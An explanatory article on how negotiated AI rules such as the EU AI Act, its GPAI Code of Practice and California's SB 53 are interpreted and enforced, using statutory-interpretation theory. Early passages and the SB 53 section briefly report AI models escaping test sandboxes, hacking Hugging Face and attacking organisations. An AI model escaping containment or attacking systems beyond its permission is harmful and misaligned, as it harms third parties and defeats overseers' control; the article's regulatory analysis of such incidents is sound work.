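# How negotiated AI rules are interpreted and enforced after adoption

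## The kinds of negotiated AI rules and who may interpret them

Negotiated AI rules, or negotiated instruments, are texts about artificial intelligence whose wording companies, governments and civil society groups have settled by bargaining. They include statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, codes of practice, technical standards, the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves, voluntary pledges and treaties. The wording is a compromise that the parties reached by trading concessions. Regulators, judges, company lawyers and engineers, most of whom took no part in the bargaining, then have to work out what the wording requires in situations the parties may never have discussed.

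A dispute over testing shows the difficulty. In July 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Act does not apply to testing before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers concluded that the Act does not cover these incidents at all. A European Commission official disagreed. According to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, the official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but held that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

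The lawyers take a textual reading, which follows the ordinary meaning of the words in their context. The official's reading is closer to a purposive one, which picks the meaning that best serves the rule's aim. The wording also partly supports the official, because the testing exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the exemption in full.

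Who settles such a disagreement depends on the kind of text the words are in. These words are in an EU regulation, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of such models, can act on its own reading. The Court of Justice of the European Union can overrule it. If the companies had only made a public promise about testing, their own reading would for most purposes be the only one that counted.

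### Six kinds of instrument

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares AI policy in seven countries and the EU, and warns against treating different kinds of policy instruments as interchangeable. A statute can create a duty but leave the details to later rules, while voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than any law but carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. The table gives one AI example of each kind. A company always interprets a text before anyone checks its reading, so the column on first interpretation names the first reader outside the company, where one exists. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, the AI Act's term for models that can do many tasks and go into many products.

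| Instrument and example | Who drafted it | Does it bind? | Who interprets it first | Who interprets it last | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute: EU AI Act | Commission, then Parliament and Council | Yes | AI Office, for GPAI models | Court of Justice of the EU | For GPAI providers, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Code of practice: GPAI Code of July 2025 | Independent experts under the AI Office, with input from companies and civil society | Only by signature, as a way to show compliance with the Act | AI Office | Court of Justice, in a case about the Act | No fine of its own; possible fine under the Act |
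| Harmonised standard: standards for high-risk AI systems | CEN and CENELEC, European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No, but it brings legal advantages | Conformity assessors and national authorities | Court of Justice | Loss of those advantages |
| Company safety framework: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | Not by itself; California law makes large developers comply | The company | California courts | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
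| Voluntary pledge: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | Companies with the UK and South Korean governments | No | The company | Nobody with power to rule on it | Reputation |
| Treaty: Council of Europe convention on AI | Council of Europe states with other governments | Yes, for parties that ratify | Each party | The parties together | Diplomatic pressure |

According to European Sources Online's chronology, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, fixed its position on the AI Act in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. Their negotiators agreed on an informal compromise text on 9 December 2023, which both institutions endorsed the next spring. In California, the push for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came partly from outside government. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025),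 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source.

Codes and standards get their legal force from the AI Act. A provider that signs the Code of Practice can use it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. It carries more weight than the Code because providers that follow it have a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities treat them as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta has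 the same legal duties as the others and must show by other adequate means that it meets them.

A company's safety framework is the least negotiated of the six, since the company writes it alone. Negotiation did shape the pledge that prompted many of these frameworks and the laws that now prescribe their topics. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies published frameworks describing the model capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they plan. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies qualified decisions as large as pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues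 concluded that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. This matters more now that California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. States and the EU can join it but companies cannot, so it will mostly affect them through the national laws that put it into effect.

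### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The Act's GPAI rules apply to providers, wherever they are based. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

GPAI providers have four main duties under the text that the Council of the EU published at adoption. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and provide it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders who have reserved their works. They must also publish a "sufficiently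 detailed" summary of the model's training content. Providers that release a model openly, with its weights and a free licence, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model presents systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the model keeps its classification.

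For these models the provider must also run evaluations, including adversarial tests for dangerous behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its marketing and use. Including development is in tension with the exemption for testing before market release.

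The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) sets out the stages in which the duties took effect. They have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that day on. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the AI Office could receive information and talk to companies but could not enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model, require corrective measures, impose fines and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model.

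A fine requires an intentional or negligent breach. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice may then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a company that appeals risks a larger one.

### SB 53's main duties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (The National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers "frontier developers", those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

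A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten listed topics. These include the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, by default every three months.

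Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term "critical safety incident" is defined narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, up to $1 million per violation. The legislators also included a clause under which the statute "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". This supports purposive readings, but it does not allow an interpreter to lower the numeric thresholds for catastrophic risk, the concept on which most of the duties rest. Those thresholds are death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

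### Interpreting, enforcing and changing a text

Someone who wants a negotiated text to work differently after adoption can interpret it, enforce it more or less strictly, or change it. Each route requires different powers and is subject to different checks.

The Commission's guidelines on GPAI models interpret the Act's definition, which is based on a model's generality and the range of tasks it can perform. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* (2025), the AI Office considered a precise list of capabilities unfeasible and proposed a numerical threshold instead. A model counts if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Parliament and the Council never voted on that threshold. A court could reject it, but until one does, a company near the threshold has good reason to plan around it.

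Enforcement choices affect how much a rule matters without changing what it means. The European Commission's published answers on enforcement (2026) describe "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal exchanges with providers, as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office used those powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information in late August 2026 (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in the dialogues.

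The argument for starting with dialogue is that it clarifies open questions and helps providers improve their practices before anyone is fined. Researchers and civil society groups argued in an open letter that the regime's credibility depends on penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Leniency may also result from a lack of resources. The Next Web reported that five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks, and that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models.

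These choices are hard to correct from outside. A company can go to court if the Commission fines it on a doubtful reading, but it has no reason to complain if the Commission lets its breach pass. Inaction is even harder to challenge in California, where only the attorney general can seek the penalty for breaking a framework, though an employee can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger.

Changing the text usually means renegotiating it. Parliament and the Council did this with a regulation of 8 July 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change when GPAI enforcement starts. Some instruments provide an easier way to make changes. The Commission may amend the 10^25 threshold itself through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, whereas California's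 Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions to the Legislature. A company can rewrite its safety framework alone, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

The difficult boundary is between interpreting a rule and changing it. The 10^23 and 10^25 figures serve much the same purpose, yet the Commission can revise the first by issuing new guidelines and needs a delegated act to revise the second. The official's position on escaped models raises the same problem with more at stake. If the exemption covers all testing before market release, as some lawyers hold, then applying the Act to an escape changes the compromise without a vote in Parliament or the Council. That would be a departure, meaning a reading that gives the text an effect its wording does not support or its parties did not accept. If the exemption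 ends where the test environment ends, the Commission is only using the power the legislators gave it.

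## How a compromise is written into the text

Negotiators often agree on less than the final text suggests, and whether later interpretations preserve their compromise depends on how much they agreed on. When they cannot agree on a rule, they can still agree on a phrase that each side expects to interpret its own way. That leaves the disagreement to the regulator, court or company lawyer who has to apply the phrase.

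### Why opponents can accept the same words

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such bargains "incompletely theorized agreements". In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argued that people in a legal dispute try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the deeper principle. For example, a company that wants its customers' trust and a campaigner who fears biological weapons could both accept that testers need 20 working days with a model. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) also describes the opposite case, in which people agree on an abstraction such as freedom of speech but disagree about what it requires.

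AI rules contain both specific numbers and abstract terms that negotiators agreed on. An agreed number of days settles ordinary cases but gives interpreters little help when the number does not fit. An abstract term, such as "fundamental rights" in the AI Act, applies to almost any case but is rarely enough to decide one.

Sunstein regards these agreements as a source of stability and a way for people who disagree to respect each other. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor is more suspicious of them. In ordinary conversation, a listener can infer more than the words mean because the speaker is trying to be understood. For example, someone who says "I've eaten" at noon means today. Marmor argues in *The Language of Law* (2014) that legislation is often strategic speech instead. Lawmakers bargain with rivals, and each side may want the words to imply something the other would reject if it were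 stated openly. They therefore leave the point undecided on purpose, and each side hopes the courts will take its view. Because the lawmakers had no single shared meaning, a purposive reading of such a clause tends to treat one side's aim as the aim of the rule.

Some vagueness, though, comes from lack of time rather than strategy. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice wrote in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had had "insufficient time" for detailed proposals. They printed open questions beside their vaguest measures, including what would count as an appropriate outside evaluator. An interpreter who later fills such a gap does not upset a bargain, because nobody had yet negotiated the point. Published drafts are often the best evidence of whether a gap was strategic or left for lack of time.

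### The drafting devices

Qualifiers such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" let the parties agree on a duty without agreeing on its size. The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires signatories to develop scenarios of how each risk could materialise, "appropriate" in number and detail. Someone has to decide whether "appropriate" means what the company judges sufficient, what its competitors usually do or the best method known. The drafters partly answered this with a general statement that the measures will often require "at least the state of the art". The first draft envisaged a more exact standard, key performance indicators that would have given companies concrete evidence to show for each measure. The chairs had dropped these by the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and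 they told readers not to expect any in the final version.

People can disagree about how far an exemption reaches and who has to prove that it applies. The disagreement over models that escape from testing is about how far an exemption reaches.

Numerical thresholds are the most definite device when the rules are adopted, but interpreters may later have to decide whether the number still covers what the parties had in mind. In a statement accompanying the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that hundreds of models may pass the Act's 10^25 threshold within a few years. A textual reader will apply the threshold to all of those models. A purposive reader may object that the legislators wanted to regulate only the most advanced ones, but the law leaves little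 room for that objection beyond the provider's right to contest the classification.

Negotiators often use optional lists to reach agreement, because one party gets its concern into the text and the other does not have to act on it. These lists leave unclear whether a company that ignores a listed item can ever be in breach.

Recitals are the explanatory clauses at the start of EU texts. Courts use them to interpret the articles that follow, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. A negotiator who has lost the argument over an article will often settle for a sentence in a recital, and interpreters must then decide how much weight to give it. The Code has recitals too, and the one on interpretation became stronger between drafts. In the first draft, signatories "intend to interpret" the safety measures in light of effective risk mitigation "when in doubt". In the final text,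 that condition is gone. All commitments "shall be interpreted in light of the objective" of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and signatories recognise that purposive interpretation is "particularly important". A company that signs the chapter therefore accepts this method of interpretation along with the duties.

The same recital leaves part of the chapter's meaning to the AI Office. Signatories accept that the chapter must be read "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". The word "any" seems to cover guidance that the Office had not yet written when they signed. Whoever hears the first complaint would have to decide how far such guidance could go before it added to their commitments or subtracted from them.

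The easiest way to write a compromise into a text is to leave the disputed point out, and one such omission led to the longest argument over the Code. The AI Act's article on evaluating systemic-risk models does not specify who must evaluate them. Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". Companies could read this as imposing no duty to bring in outsiders, while others could read it as legislators leaving the choice to the Code.

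### External evaluation in the EU Code

The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December, a third in March 2025 and the final text on 10 July. They received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position statement from the think tank Interface, describes mandatory third-party assessment as arguably the most contentious measure throughout.

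The first draft committed signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". How much testing this required depended on the meaning of "sufficient", and the chairs asked readers when such testing might be "counterproductive or unnecessary". The third draft required signatories to obtain an independent assessment before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The commitment did not specify who would make that judgment, and a separate measure set the conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft's safeguards were "considerably diluted" overall but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves.

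Industry groups objected to the duty itself. Kroet (2025), in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, quoted Elias Papadopoulos of the lobby group DOT Europe, who said mandatory third-party assessment was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself". This textual argument is correct as far as the article goes. Companies also had a practical argument. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticized provisions as "inconsistent with ecosystem readiness". If there are too few competent evaluators, a strict duty could delay releases without making anyone safer.

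Soder and Oueslati replied that a provider who tests its own model is writing and grading its own exam. They noted that EU law already requires outside checks on boilers and medical devices, and yearly outside scrutiny of very large online platforms. To deal with the shortage of evaluators, they proposed making external assessment the default and exempting a provider only if a four-week search finds no qualified evaluator.

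The final text resembles that proposal. Signatories must use independent external evaluators unless the model counts as "a similarly safe or safer model" or they have failed to appoint anyone qualified "despite using early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that relies on the second exception must consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The chairs may have taken the idea from Soder and Oueslati, but others may have asked for the same thing.

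The chairs also replaced "deemed sufficiently safe" with a test that an outsider can check. To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than a reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A new frontier model will usually fail the first condition and so need outside evaluators.

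A provider may disregard "minor increases" in capability if they do not materially raise the risk, and a model that has completed the Code's full assessment can serve as the reference for the next one. The appendix does not clearly prevent a company from raising capability a great deal in small steps and comparing each model only with the last. An interpreter who relies on the recital about purpose would probably add the steps together, but one who keeps to the wording might not. It is also unclear whether a search for evaluators counts if the company offered terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

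### Fundamental rights in the EU Code

The dispute about fundamental rights was over one sentence of the Act, its definition of systemic risk. The definition begins with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and goes on to list negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Readers who stress the opening words will leave out harms that weaker models also cause, such as ordinary bias, while readers who stress the list will include them.

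The first draft already made one rights risk mandatory and left most of the others optional. It listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic, including "large-scale discrimination", but mentioned fundamental rights in general only among the further risks that signatories "may identify".

The third draft also made assessing the risk of discrimination optional, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology. Providers had to assess a risk on the optional list only if it was "specific to the high impact capabilities" of their models. The drafters' stated reason was that these risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

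CDT pointed out that Recital 110 of the Act lists harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk, and that the Act ties systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also argued that some bias grows with capability, since researchers had found that larger models can be more prejudiced against African-American English even as they understand it better. Finally, it noted gaps in other laws, such as the Digital Services Act, whose risk assessments apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The argument from reach seems the weakest, because the opening words of the definition still have to mean something. The argument about growing bias is stronger, because it shows that some rights risks qualify even under the narrow reading.

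In a joint letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups also objected to voluntary treatment of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. People who had negotiated the Act wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen in March 2025 that a voluntary approach to rights "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", meaning the December 2023 deal between Parliament and the Council. Fortune (2025) published the negotiators' letter. The first signatory, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told the magazine that the political climate might have contributed to the change.

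The letter is unusually good evidence about a compromise, because its signatories came from several political groups and included Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council. But negotiators who accepted an ambiguous sentence can each sincerely remember that their own reading was the agreed one, and the companies and governments that preferred the narrow reading did not sign.

The final text gave each side something. "Risks to fundamental rights" became one of five types of risk that signatories must draw on when they compile their initial list, with discrimination, privacy and abusive images among the examples. Next, signatories analyse the listed risks and identify which are systemic, partly by their "essential characteristics". One of these is that the risk "is specific to high-impact capabilities". Only four risks skip this filter, and a signatory must always assess them:

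- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A company must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude, if it gives reasons, that it does not need to do more. If a regulator disputes that conclusion, the recital on interpretation refers both of them to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is the sentence the parties disagreed about.

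Both sides continued the dispute after the compromise. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, the conservative MEP Axel Voss said the group of lawmakers still thought the Code narrowed the Act. They also complained that nobody had consulted Parliament on the late changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. The industry association CCIA called the text overly prescriptive and beyond the Act's scope. The chairs urged the Commission to announce enforcement priorities that apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Such guidance would support the narrow reading more than the Code's wording does.

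### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislators kept the subject of their first frontier AI bill but changed who sets the standard. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024, and Wiener's SB 53 became law the following year. The table compares SB 1047 with two stages of SB 53. The July stage includes changes that an Assembly committee proposed that month, as described in the California Legislature's analysis.

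| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Ban if the risk of catastrophic harm is "unreasonable" | No ban; developer publishes its reasons for release | No ban; developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Before release | Every year from 2030 | No duty; safety framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
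| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No duty to be able to |
| Public oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues |

The decisive word in SB 1047 was "unreasonable", so a court would have had to decide how much risk is too much, against a standard that the company did not write. The July version of SB 53 instead required a developer to describe "how, if at all," it leaves some models out of its safety plan, and "the extent to which, and how," it will use third parties. A developer that uses no third parties could comply with the second requirement by saying so. The Legislature's analysts wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". This wording changes the interpreter's question from whether the risk was acceptable to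 whether the company published a plan and followed it.

The people who asked for this change did not all want the same thing. Newsom's veto message called for "severe consequences for bad actors" but also for rules with a better empirical basis. He then set up an expert working group, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for the new bill. The advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 accepted a law about transparency. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even that, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless amended. The committee based the bill's audit duty on the working group's recommendations and delayed it until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the market. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports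 that the Legislature removed the duty before passage.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the second bill as "softened to overcome industry pushback". Wiener told KQED that the aim was a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. "Softened" is a fair summary of the move from SB 1047, but some of the changes after July 2025 widened the bill and others narrowed it. It became wider when the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 to more than 50. It became narrower when the revenue test for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and when property damage alone stopped counting in cases where a developer loses control of a model. The final text also dropped a proposal to let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation.

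Newsom's veto message criticised SB 1047 partly for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", yet SB 53 has much the same focus. The committee had added the revenue test to spare smaller startups, a concern that is in tension with the governor's objection.

California courts generally treat the Legislature's removal of a provision it had considered as evidence against reading that provision back into the statute. A company could use this argument if the attorney general claimed that a safety framework without outside audits is inadequate under SB 53. The attorney general could cite the statute's liberal-construction clause and the duty to address outside assessors in the framework. The company has the stronger argument on audits, because the deletion was specific and the clause is general. The drafting history helps the company much less with provisions that survived every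 version, such as the duty to manage catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models.

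## When an interpretation undoes a compromise

The California Legislature deleted an outside audit requirement from SB 53 before passing the bill. If a California court then held that a safety framework without outside audits breaches the law, developers would have to meet a requirement that the bill's supporters had given up, while the supporters kept whatever they got in return. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether a court may do this when the result serves the law's aim. Most of that debate concerns statutes passed by the US Congress, but the main arguments apply to any text negotiated between opponents.

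### The argument for holding interpreters to the words

American judges mostly agree that Congress makes the law and that their own job is to interpret it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), textualists and purposivists disagree about how to do that job faithfully, especially when Congress probably did not foresee the dispute. In *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* (2006), the law professor John Manning summarises the traditional purposivist view that Congress passes statutes to achieve some aim, so judges should follow a law's purpose when its wording conflicts with it.

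Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, denied that a statute has a single spirit to follow. His article *Statutes' Domains* (1983), which is widely regarded as a foundation of textualism according to *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives*, argued that courts should apply a law only to the cases its makers anticipated and expressly resolved, unless they had plainly authorised courts to develop it further. A year later he defended this view by arguing that if laws grow out of deals among interest groups, a judge does not help Congress by giving one group more of what it sought. "What Congress wanted was the compromise, not the objectives of the contending interests", he wrote (quoted in Selby 2016, *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains*).

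SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a line legislators drew to spare smaller companies. A judge who extended those duties to a developer with $400 million in revenue might well make the public safer, but would also erase that line, and some legislators might not have voted for the bill without it.

The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1986, in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had relied on the law's "plain purpose" to extend the statutory definition of a bank to institutions that did much of what banks do but fell outside the wording. The justices unanimously ruled against it. They reasoned that members of Congress may want to solve the same problem but disagree sharply about how, so the final wording may reflect "hard-fought compromises" that an appeal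 to purpose would override.

A year later, in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the idea to criminal sentences. Congress had required at least two extra years in prison for anyone who commits a felony while on release awaiting trial. An older statute let judges suspend sentences and order probation instead, and an appeals court held that the new law took this power away for the extra sentence. The majority reversed, reasoning that no law pursues its purpose at all costs and that deciding what to sacrifice for an aim is the core of a legislator's work. Congress had toughened the sentence without removing the judges' older power, so they still had it.

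Manning then gave the argument a constitutional basis. A federal bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, so a determined minority can often demand a concession as "the price of assent". Judges cannot find out afterwards which clause won the last few votes. An odd or half-finished provision may be a slip, or it may be what a reluctant senator insisted on. Manning therefore wants judges to enforce clear wording even where it fits badly with the rest of the law. He also warns that when judges appeal to a law's purpose, they shift the "level of generality" of the deal, so that legislators who agreed to one specific measure are treated as having agreed to its whole aim.

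The argument also matters for future bargains. A company can accept audits in exchange for a precise limit on them if it trusts regulators to follow the wording. If it expects regulators to interpret the rule as allowing audits beyond that limit, it has a reason to oppose audits altogether.

### How much an interpreter can know about the deal

Selby's main objection is that this theory protects bargains that may never have existed. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, gave tax credits for insurance bought on an exchange "established by the State". Read literally, the words left out people in states where the federal government had set up the exchange. An appeals court accepted that reading, reasoning that "legislating often entails compromises that courts must respect". But more than two dozen Democrats and Republicans who had worked on the law gave The New York Times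 accounts that pointed to a drafting error. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), six Supreme Court justices upheld the credits, relying on the law's structure and central aim.

Selby accepts that judges should respect an awkward deal when there is evidence of one. In *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010), for instance, the Supreme Court could trace the compromise through successive bills. Congress first considered letting the securities regulator challenge investment advisers' pay that was not "reasonable", but settled on a "fiduciary duty" after industry objected. Most of the AI compromises described so far can also be traced, because the drafts of the Code and the amendments to SB 53 are public. The late changes to the Code are harder to reconstruct.

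For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Gluck and Bressman interviewed 137 congressional staff who draft US statutes, asking each the same 171 questions. The interviews took place over five months in 2011 and 2012, and the staff, nearly all lawyers, came from both parties and both chambers. Asked why statutes contain ambiguous wording, 99% accepted the need for consensus as a reason, 93% the complexity of the issue, 92% lack of time and 91% a wish to leave decisions to an agency. Respondents could agree with several reasons, so the percentages do not show how often each one was decisive.

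The need for consensus fits the bargaining argument well, but other answers fit textualism badly. The staff said that they do not consult dictionaries, that they repeat themselves on purpose to satisfy political stakeholders, and that committees drafting different parts of one law may use a word differently. They regarded legislative history, meaning the committee reports and debates that accompany a bill, as the most important tool of interpretation after the text itself. Yet several commented that the political deal can be virtually impossible to find in that history, as Manning would expect. In the survey's second part, Bressman and Gluck reported that personnel and procedure affect the details of drafting more than the courts' rules of interpretation do.

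The answers about agencies suggest where drafters draw the line between filling a gap in a law and changing it. Almost all respondents (99%) intended agencies to settle implementation details, but only 28% intended them to settle major policy questions. If EU negotiators think the same way, which this survey cannot show, a regulator's method for counting training operations would be a detail, but a decision to regulate something the text exempts would not.

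Gluck and Bressman's respondents were volunteers from a pool of roughly 650 lawyers, and they were staff, not elected members. They described their general practice, so their answers cannot establish what the parties to a particular statute agreed. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that every vague phrase reflects a bargain. Some of the gaps in the EU Code's first draft, for example, were due to lack of time.

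A full record of the debates still leaves an interpreter with choices. Easterbrook (1994) warned that judges "hear in the debates what we prefer to hear", though he took this as a reason to use the debates cautiously, not to ignore them. Eskridge and Nourse (2021) make a similar complaint about textualists, who have to choose which words to stress and which context to read them in. They propose that textualists constrain those choices by looking at how a law's authors explained it to ordinary readers.

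### The case for reading beyond the words

Negotiators rarely share one intention. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked whether an interpreter should consider the states of mind of every legislator, only those who voted in favour, or also the officials who wrote the draft and the lobbyists who pressed for changes. For the EU Code, the candidates would include the chairs, the AI Office, the companies that signed and hundreds of people who commented on drafts. This is a serious problem for a purposive reading meant to recover what "the parties" wanted. It is also a problem for Easterbrook, because parties to an incompletely theorized agreement may have accepted the same words while understanding them differently. If so, enforcing the words protects a deal only as far as their meaning is clear.

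Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, two purposivist scholars of the 1950s, gave up the search for a legislature's actual intention. They told judges to assume that a legislature consists of reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes. This rule is workable, but it suits a deliberately half-hearted law poorly because it encourages judges to finish what the legislators chose to leave undone.

Eskridge (1987), in *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, went further, arguing that where the text does not settle a question and circumstances have changed, judges should read a statute in light of present conditions as well as those in which it was passed. This approach is attractive for AI law because a reading tied to what negotiators of the AI Act expected in 2023 could leave new dangers uncovered until legislators amend it. None of those negotiators had seen a model get out of a test and attack a company,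 for example.

Brudney, in *Statutory Interpretation as Diplomacy*, admires Eskridge's theory of dynamic statutory interpretation as a description of what courts do but doubts it as advice. Brudney worries that it lets judges reshape the legislature's priorities in response to later developments that the courts often helped to create, and that Congress is slow to respond. According to *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation in the Administrative State*, this worry has less force when a regulator interprets the statute, because an agency that makes rules and picks its cases cannot avoid adapting the statute. In *The Dynamic Theorization of Statutory Interpretation* (2011), Eskridge raised the possibility that legislators could draft statutes to limit or increase this adaptation. The AI Act's legislators arguably did both, since they let the Commission update the 10^25 threshold by delegated act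 but gave it no general power to update the rest. A textualist would infer that the Commission may not use interpretation to revise the other provisions.

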